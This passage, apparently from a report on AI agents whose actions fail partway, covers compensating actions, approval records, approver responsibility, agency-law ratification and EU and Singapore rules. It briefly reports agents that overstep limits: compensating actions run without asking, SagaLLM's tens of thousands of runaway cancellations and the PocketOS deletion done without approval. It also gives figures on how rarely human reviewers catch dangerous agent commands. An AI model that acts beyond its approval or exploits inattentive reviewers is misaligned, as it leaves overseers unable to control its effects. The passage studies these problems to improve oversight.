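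Two details of the published procedure would cause problems for payments. RAC marks a call that returns an error as failed and rolls back only completed calls, so it could miss a payment that went through but timed out. The rollback also stops at the first compensating action that fails, and RAC reports the error to the user. If the company recalled its 24 payments this way and the first supplier refused, the software would not send requests to the other 23, and the company would recover none of the $120,000, even if most of those suppliers would have returned the money. For independent payments, the software should record each refusal and continue with the rest.

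Perera and colleagues compared RAC with three alternatives on failures that the task description did not mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
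| Book three people's flights when the third booking always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight task is closest to an all-or-nothing payment batch, because the agent must cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. All four systems failed this task in every run with GPT-5.4, the stronger model. Three runs per task are too few to rank the systems reliably, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM before testing it because the published code did not run properly. Still, the results give no reason to expect that a better model alone will solve the problem.

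On standard customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. Their resource use differed more when something unexpected happened. In an extra test without limits on the permanently failing machines, SagaLLM ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions over ten rounds of planning. These actions were simulated, but a payment agent with the same fault could flood a bank with recall requests. Automatic compensation therefore needs a limit on the number of actions as well as on the amount of money.

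Chang and Geng's own tests of SagaLLM include planning under disruption. In one, a relative flying in for a family dinner arrives three hours late. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new plan that left the oven unattended, which the instructions forbade. SagaLLM uses separate agents to check for such errors, and each sees only a small part of the problem. These checks may help an agent choose a sound new plan after a failure, but they do not test whether a hotel will accept a cancellation.

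### How well agents recover

An agent that can do a job is not necessarily able to repair it. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured the two abilities separately. They ran each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault, and then calculated how often the agent recovered in the tasks that it could complete without one:

CRSR = P(success | fault, competent)

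In the main study, two small Llama models worked on 12 business tasks and completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the reply to a successful change got lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they were able to do. This figure is the conditional recovery success rate (CRSR). Software that simply retried after an error caused a duplicate effect in 53.3% of its runs.

A further test used Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four tasks, and moved the fault to different moments.

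| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys where the service supports them | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

In the middle column, the fault left a single step half done. This is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on sagas, because a saga assumes that each step happens completely or not at all. Checking first helped in only one of the four tasks, where a look-up showed that a new server was already running, so the software could go on to the next step. In another task, an interrupted Git operation had left a lock file that the software had no permitted way to remove, so every later attempt failed. An agent needs to be able to see the half-finished state and to have a tool that can repair it.

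Keeping a log alone was not enough either. In the main study, a method that recorded every change but had no prepared reversals and could not query the service recovered in 43.9% of tasks, compared with 42.8% for simple retries.

Despite its name, UndoBench does not measure how often an undo works. Sah and colleagues did not interrupt any compensating actions, and they left sagas out of the comparison because the agents had no prepared reversals. The results also come from few tasks, and the researchers added the check-first method after the main study. The results do support testing recovery separately from ordinary performance, as does *Recovery-Bench*, which starts agents in the middle of failed runs. GPT-5 did comparatively poorly from a clean start but improved significantly in that setting.

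### Does a compensating action need its own approval?

A compensating action has a new effect of its own, so somebody must have permitted it. SagaLLM, STRATUS and RAC all run compensating actions without first asking a person. SagaLLM does ask the user to accept the revised travel plan, but only after it has cancelled the old bookings. A company whose agent moves money should decide more deliberately where the permission comes from.

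The manager can approve the compensating action together with the original one. Someone who wants the flight only with the hotel has effectively already decided to cancel the flight if the hotel booking fails. Advance approval also avoids delays that could make completed steps harder to undo. If waiting an hour for the manager lowers the chance of recovering each payment from 90% to 80%, the expected loss on $120,000 of payments rises by $12,000. But the manager has to decide without knowing what will happen before the compensating action runs. If a supplier has already shipped the goods, recalling the payment could start a dispute that the manager would have avoided.

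Asking for approval when the need arises solves that problem, because the manager can see which payments went out, what a reversal would cost and who has already relied on the money. Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch follows this stricter rule. A person in the loop would also probably notice something wrong long before the 34,000th cancellation. But the manager may be asleep, and someone facing a half-finished batch may agree to any clean-up the software proposes.

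Automatic compensation within limits makes sense for frequent reversals that restore the company's own systems. If an engineer had to approve every restored setting in STRATUS, the outage would last longer and the engineer would learn little from each request. The limits should cover the targets, the amount, the number of attempts, the fees and the time. Whoever sets the limits cannot foresee every case, so the software has to stop when a case does not clearly fit them.

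A compensating action therefore always needs permission, but not always a new click.

| Situation | Permission |
|---|---|
| The action exactly restores the company's own data, and nobody else has relied on the change | Automatic, within limits |
| The action affects outsiders, but the approver can foresee the targets and the highest cost | In advance, in the failure clause |
| The cost exceeds the clause, or the first attempt failed and the next would use another method | New approval |
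| Nobody knows whether the original effect happened | None until somebody finds out |

A new approval has to name the compensating action. POLAR has an optional mode that asks for consent before an irreversible step, but it first searches the user's recent messages for a word such as "yes", so an answer to an earlier question could count as permission for something else.

### What the record should contain

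The company should never edit the original approval to match what happened, because it is evidence of what the manager knew and permitted at 14:05. If an accountant changed "40 invoices, $200,000" to "24 invoices, $120,000", the manager would appear to have approved a partial batch that nobody ever proposed. Deleting the approval after a successful recall would be just as misleading, because the payments would then look unauthorised.

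Corrections belong in *compensating records*, new entries that refer to the old ones. Each entry needs:

- its own number, the time and the numbers of the entries it follows from
- the exact effect, with the target and the amount
- the permission behind it, such as a clause in the original approval
- the person or program that acted
- the evidence, such as a bank's reply
- whatever is still open.

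Because the correction refers to an earlier entry, an auditor can trace a returned payment back to the person who permitted both the payment and its recall. *Always-On Agents* likewise requires that a commitment an agent has made to outsiders remain traceable to the record that authorised it.

The record also has to distinguish an action that stopped halfway from one that never ran. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a certificate for each action that collects the approval, the evidence and the result. The certificate has separate forms of proof for execution, pending execution, partial execution and non-execution. It closes with a proof of non-execution if the manager rejects the batch, and with a proof of partial execution if the batch stops after 24 payments. An ordinary log might have no "completed" entry in either case, so a reader could miss that $120,000 had already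 been paid.

An action still counts as partially executed after a recall, because the money left the company's account and came back, and the suppliers saw both movements. Wang's four forms have no separate category for an effect that somebody has undone, so the compensation needs its own entries.

Wang's certificate also shows how much of the expected evidence is present. If the software should have produced four receipts and only two exist, completeness is 50%. In a test with 96 recorded actions, average completeness was 51.6%, largely because some of the systems could only report on an action afterwards. When Wang removed the part that protects the record's integrity, the software still made every routing decision correctly, but none of the records had a stable fingerprint for later comparison. A company can therefore have a working approval process and be unable to show that nobody has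 altered its records. Wang keeps the full set of test cases private, so outsiders cannot check these figures.

### Recalling the forty payments

Suppose that the 40 payments are a joint settlement, which takes effect only if every supplier receives its money. The manager approves them at 14:05 with this failure clause:

> Pay all 40 suppliers or none. If any payment definitely fails, send no more and request one recall of each payment that went out. If a recall is refused, continue with the rest. Ask me before trying to recover money in any other way.

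The run stops at 14:20, with 24 payments confirmed, $8,000 in doubt and 15 payments unsent. The bank later reports that the $8,000 payment never went out and cannot go out, because the supplier has closed its account. The settlement can no longer succeed, so the clause requires the company to recall the other payments. The complete record could look like this:

| No. | Time | Type | Follows from | Entry | Evidence or permission |
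|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 14:05 | Approval | – | Pay 40 suppliers $200,000, all or none, with the clause above | Finance manager, logged in personally |
| 2 | Mon 14:20 | Outcome | 1 | Partial execution: 24 paid ($120,000), 1 unknown ($8,000), 15 not sent ($72,000) | Provider's confirmations and the request log |
| 3 | Mon 14:50 | Correction | 2 | The $8,000 payment did not happen and cannot happen later | Bank's written reply |
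| 4 | Mon 14:52 | Decision | 1, 3 | The batch cannot be completed, so the 15 unsent payments are cancelled and the recalls may start | Failure clause in entry 1 |
| 5 | Mon 14:55 | Compensation | 4 | The payment program requests 24 recalls, $120,000 in total, each with its own key | Failure clause in entry 1 |
| 6 | Wed 11:00 | Compensation outcome | 5 | 21 payments returned, $104,000 | Company's bank statement |
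| 7 | Wed 11:00 | Compensation outcome | 5 | Three recalls refused, $16,000 | Refusals from the suppliers' banks |
| 8 | Wed 15:30 | Residual effect | 1, 6, 7 | Three suppliers still hold $16,000, and 21 others saw a payment arrive and leave again | Finance manager decides against further attempts |

Entry 3 corrects entry 2 without replacing it. At 14:20, "unknown" was the right description, and an auditor who wants to know why the recalls started only at 14:55 will need to see entry 2. Entries 4 and 5 rely on permission the manager gave in advance. To deduct the $16,000 from the three suppliers' next invoices, the company would need a new approval, because the clause forbids other methods.

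The amounts should add up to the original approval:

$104,000 returned + $16,000 still paid + $80,000 never paid = $200,000

The $80,000 consists of the failed $8,000 payment and the $72,000 that the agent never sent. A bank balance alone would show only that the company has $16,000 less, as if the manager had chosen to pay three suppliers. But the manager had asked for all 40 payments or none.

An accurate final status for this batch is "partly compensated, $16,000 outstanding", which does not specify who accepts the loss. If one of the three suppliers returns $4,000 the following month, the accountant adds a ninth entry that reduces the outstanding amount to $12,000 and leaves the eighth entry unchanged.

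## What the approver answers for

When the joint settlement ended, three suppliers still held $16,000 that the finance manager had decided to stop asking for. The manager had approved the payments, and the manager's failure clause had triggered the recalls. Whether the manager should answer for the $16,000 depends on which decisions the manager made with that one signature, and on what the manager could see and do at the time.

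### Four decisions behind one signature

An action that fails partway can need four separate decisions, and they don't have to come from the same person.

| Decision | What somebody agrees to | In the joint settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the action | These effects may happen under these conditions | Finance manager, Monday 14:05 |
| Approve its continuation after a failure | The rest may go ahead although something has gone wrong | Finance manager, in advance: no more payments once one has definitely failed |
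| Approve the undoing | New actions may counteract the completed ones | Finance manager, in advance: one recall for each payment |
| Accept the residual effect | The company will live with what nobody could undo | Nobody yet |

The approval at 14:05 settled everything except the residual effect. Nobody could have known then which suppliers would refuse, but the clause could have limited that effect, for example to $20,000 in refused recalls. The manager's decision on Wednesday to stop trying ends the work, but nobody has yet agreed that the company will bear the $16,000.

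This decision should go to somebody with authority over sums of that size, such as the finance director. The manager who approved the failed batch is a poor choice because they have a motive to write off the remainder quietly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is consistent with choosing someone more senior. It notes that some risk always remains after a company has limited what its agents can do, asks the company to decide whether it can tolerate that risk, and gives senior leaders the job of setting the overall approach to risk. Leaders who accepted that some batches would fail are in a better position to accept the loss from one.

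The decisions are different in the ordinary batch, where confirmed payments stand and nothing has to be undone. The manager approves the list at 14:05. By 15:30 the company has blocked one of the 15 suppliers whose payments the agent never sent, and the manager decides separately whether the other 14 payments may continue. If the bank can't confirm whether the $8,000 payment went out, somebody still has to accept that uncertainty.

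American law doesn't assume that permission to start a task is permission to continue it. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a human agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the person who gave it would no longer agree. For example, a clerk told to pay all 40 suppliers or none should stop on learning that one has closed its account. The Restatement is a summary of case law, not a statute, but courts often follow it.

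For a small purchase, one person can make all four decisions in one click. The record should still list them separately, so that a later reader doesn't take permission to pay as acceptance of a loss.

### Who must be told, and when

A failure notice is most useful while its reader can still change something. If the bank takes same-day recalls until 16:00 and the manager usually needs 40 minutes to respond, a notice after 15:20 comes too late. For the joint settlement, a sensible schedule would be:

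| Who | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | What went out, what is unknown, and what the software will do next | When the run stops, 14:20 |
| Accountant who can ask the bank | The identifier and amount of each doubtful request | 14:20 |
| The 24 suppliers who received money | The company is about to ask for it back | Before the recalls start at 14:55 |
| The 16 suppliers who received nothing | The settlement has failed | The same afternoon |
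| Engineer in charge of the payment program | The timeout and the logs | Before the next batch runs |
| Finance director | How much may stay unrecovered | When a bank refuses the first recall |

The manager needs the notice even though the clause already determines the next step. In the 35 minutes before the recalls start, the manager might remember that one supplier has already shipped goods, and could hold back that supplier's recall. The suppliers need early notice too, because they may make decisions based on having the money.

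Somebody also has to be available to read the notice. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends passing an unanswered approval request to a second reviewer or a manager, and normally blocking the operation if nobody responds. The same arrangement would work for failure notices, but blocking only prevents new effects, so it doesn't help a supplier who is already loading a truck.

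### Is the approver responsible for the outcome?

A simple rule would make the approver responsible for whatever follows. There would always be a named person to hold to account, nobody could shift the blame to the software, and approvers would have a strong reason to be careful. A US aviation regulation similarly makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft.

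The rule looks worse when applied to particular failures.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The list clearly showed a supplier that the company had blocked, and the manager approved it | The manager |
| The screen showed $8,000, but the program sent $80,000 | Whoever built and tested the payment program |
| Two servers used one approval, and the supplier received the money twice | Whoever runs the agent software |
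| The manager read that an $8,000 payment was in doubt, and approved a second one | The manager, for knowingly taking the risk |
| A supplier refused a recall that the clause allowed | The company, since nobody may have decided badly |

None of these things would have happened without the manager's approval, so leading to an outcome can't be what makes the manager responsible for it. A better rule is that approvers answer for the decision, given what they knew or should have asked. If only what they knew counted, an approver could avoid responsibility by never opening the list.

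For this to be fair, the approver needs four things:

- **An accurate display.** AWS warns that review becomes a formality if the reviewer sees only the proposed action, without the reasons, the data behind it or the possible consequences.
- **Enough time.** At ten seconds per payment, 40 payments take nearly seven minutes to read. AWS recommends logging when the reviewer received the request and when they answered. If the gap was 12 seconds, the manager didn't read the list. If the company sends five such lists an hour, it has made careful reading almost impossible.
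- **The power to refuse.** The software has to obey a refusal, and the manager's superiors must not routinely overrule it or punish the delay.
- **Notice of failure.** A manager who never heard that the batch had stopped can't answer for its continuation.

If one of these is missing, responsibility shifts towards whoever should have provided it. A legal commentary on the PocketOS deletion, published by Mondaq, assigns responsibility in roughly this way, citing an access token with far too many permissions, a hosting service that asked for no confirmation, backups stored beside the live data, and a set-up that let the agent delete things without approval. No approver had clicked "yes". If somebody had, the token, the missing confirmation and the badly placed backups would have been just as serious but would probably have received less attention.

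### Blame and the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and a reading from another tank misled the operators into shutting off pumps that would have helped. The press blamed human error, but plant managers had known about the clogging that began the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

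Elish also mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal that resembles an approval prompt. The car would choose when to change lanes, and the driver would "sign off" by clicking the turn signal. The click takes little effort, but it makes the lane change look like the driver's own decision.

The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine displayed an error suggesting it had not delivered a dose when it had. Technicians repeated the treatment, and patients received massive overdoses. Resending a payment after a timeout risks the same mistake. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had spent months on the cause before the public heard of the accidents. Companies can likewise examine the logs before blaming anyone.

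Elish's cases show that misplaced blame happens, but not how often. They are a few famous accidents, the analysis concerns press coverage and public opinion more than legal liability, and some of the operators did make serious mistakes. But the argument fits approvals well. An inquiry into the 40 payments would probably start with the approval record, which has the manager's name on it and may not mention the engineer who chose the time limit for requests.

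Supporters of named sign-off can reply that naming an approver gives that person a reason to check. If no specific person approves a payment list, everyone can assume that a colleague has checked it. A manager who will have to explain a duplicate payment is more likely to look for one. Elish also accepts that holding people to account is reasonable because machines can't answer to society.

The reply is convincing only where the approver could find the fault by looking. Even a careful manager could not see that two servers are about to use the same approval. An engineer could find out by testing the software, so the engineer should sign the test results. IMDA describes a similar arrangement at the accounting firm PwC Singapore, whose agents draft sections of internal reports. One person answers for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, the developers answer for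 the design and monitoring, and specialists approve the text. When several people each answer for something they can check, more people have a reason to look, and less of the blame falls on whoever gives the final approval.

### How often people say yes

The most detailed current figures on whether approvers look at what they approve come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Wu and colleagues cited an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

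A high approval rate isn't enough to show that a user is careless. Suppose two users each review the same 1,000 requests from an agent, ten of which are harmful, and each approves 97% of them. The careful user's 30 refusals include all ten harmful requests, while the careless user refuses 30 at random and catches, on average, 0.3 of the harmful ones.

The figure also leaves out requests that users never see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Some of these users may have other safeguards, but they aren't reviewing each command.

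To measure care more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

This is good evidence that people miss dangerous requests when they face a long series of prompts, but weaker evidence about a finance manager. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so the experiment couldn't test whether a name on the record makes people more careful. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support a product that replaces most prompts with an automated check,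 though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The low catch rate makes waiting for approval less valuable. The earlier emergency repair example assumed that an approver would catch 80% of errors, which made the check worth $4,000. At 13.6%, it would be worth $680.

Users seem to reject more when they have more to judge. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach. Still, the difference supports asking for one approval of a whole payment list instead of 40 separate approvals.

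IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers refuse or change an action and how quickly they respond. The refusal rate alone can mislead, as it does with the 1,000 requests. A company could learn more by occasionally adding a false account number to a practice list that can't trigger real payments and counting how many approvers notice.

### Approval after the fact

A person who learns of an action only after it has happened may still want to approve it. Agency law, which covers people acting on behalf of others, calls such approval *ratification*. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the definition in section 4.01, under which affirming an earlier act gives it the same effect as if the agent had been authorised.

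The 24 confirmed payments don't need ratification, because the manager authorised them. But suppose that in the ordinary batch, a payments clerk ignores the failure clause, sends the $8,000 again and pays the 15 unsent invoices without asking. The manager finds out the next morning. Assuming the manager has authority to decide for the company, the Restatement's rules would apply roughly as follows:

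| Section | Rule | The clerk's payments |
|---|---|---|
| 4.01 | Ratification gives the act the effect of prior authority | The company treats the payments as its own |
| 4.02 | The effect reaches back in time, with exceptions | If the company ratifies only to avoid a loss, the clerk isn't off the hook |
| 4.03 | The actor must have acted, or claimed to act, for whoever ratifies | The clerk paid in the company's name |
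| 4.04 | Whoever ratifies must have existed at the time of the act and have legal capacity now | No difficulty here |
| 4.05 | Ratification can come too late to be fair to outsiders | A supplier may already have withdrawn from the deal |
| 4.06 | Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts | The manager must know about the first $8,000 attempt |
| 4.07 | Ratification must cover the whole of a single transaction | The company can't keep only the parts it likes |

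DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (its principal drafter), explains in *Ratification* that to ratify an act, a person must know all the material facts and consent to that specific act. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, also requires a conscious decision made with full knowledge of the relevant events. A manager who clicks "accept" under the words "batch completed", unaware that the $8,000 may have gone out twice, has probably not ratified the second payment.

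However, Section 4.06 protects only people who didn't realise they lacked important facts. A manager who reads that the first payment is in doubt and accepts the second anyway has knowingly taken the risk.

The ban on partial ratification protects the other party. If the clerk had promised a supplier a $500 fee for early delivery, the company couldn't keep the early delivery and refuse the fee. The manager can still accept some batches that stopped halfway. Forty independent invoices are probably 40 transactions, so the manager could ratify the clerk's 15 payments and reject the duplicate. The joint settlement, however, is one transaction. If only 24 suppliers have received money, approving those payments afterwards can't turn them into the settlement the manager wanted, and the company would have to negotiate a new deal.

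Cleaning up after a failure is also different from approving it. DeMott describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered the $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money, but the court held that this didn't clearly follow. By the same reasoning, a company that accepts $104,000 in returned payments hasn't necessarily approved how its software handled the batch.

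Silence is riskier because, as DeMott notes, courts can infer ratification when a person knows what happened and either keeps the benefit or stays silent where the other party would reasonably take silence as consent. German law allows the other party to demand an answer and treats two weeks without one as a refusal. A company that reviews its agents' actions afterwards should state in its own rules what an unanswered notice means.

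The law is unsettled on how far any of this applies to AI agents. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook, states that a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. If software is only a tool, the company made the payments itself from the start, and there may be nothing to ratify. A court might instead ask whether the person who set up the software exceeded their authority, or whether its supplier broke a contract. Section 4.03 is another obstacle, because the Ninth Circuit held in a case about an unlawful text message that companies can't ratify the act of someone who was neither their agent nor claiming to be.

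Ratification is therefore a useful model for the questions a later approver should answer, but not a reliable guide to who pays. Ratifying an action can also increase a company's liability. According to DeMott, the people who invoke ratification in American courts are mostly outsiders, often trying to hold an employer liable for an employee's wrongdoing.

### Duties in the EU and Singapore

The EU AI Act requires oversight and record-keeping for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, as well as AI in some regulated products. These rules would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not the manager's agent, because paying supplier invoices is not a listed use.

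| Article | Who has the main duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or markets it under its own name | Automatic logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system |
| 14 | The provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Overseers who can understand the system's limits, notice faults, resist over-reliance on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely |
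| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitoring; and logs kept for at least six months |

Article 26 also requires deployers to report some failures. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately. A batch of invoices that an agent left half paid would rarely trigger either duty. All these duties fall on the organisations or individuals that act as providers or deployers, and an employee does not become subject to them merely by approving an action.

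The duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had entered into force on 27 July and moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

None of the three articles explicitly addresses partial execution. Article 14 comes closest, because its stop function must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. But suppose someone stops a hiring agent after it has sent 60 of 100 rejection letters. The agent may be in a safe state even though 40 applicants have heard nothing. The articles don't specify who may release the remaining letters or withdraw the ones already sent.

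Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which is guidance rather than law, holds organisations and the people who oversee agents accountable for what the agents do. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including payments, and refusal by default when the responsible people can't be reached. It also describes a mode in which an agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* dates the launch to 22 January 2026, and IMDA last updated the framework on 5 June.

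That at least treats a failure as a moment for a new decision. However, the chapter on human accountability gives no rule for actions that stop halfway, and refusing further actions leaves the completed ones in place. One of the framework's examples is a payroll agent from the company Terminal 3. A human resources director sets a ceiling for the monthly bank transfer, hardware blocks anything beyond the agent's authority, and a permanent log records every step. The example doesn't cover what should happen if some employees receive their salaries and others don't, so a company that copies this design would have to write that rule itself.
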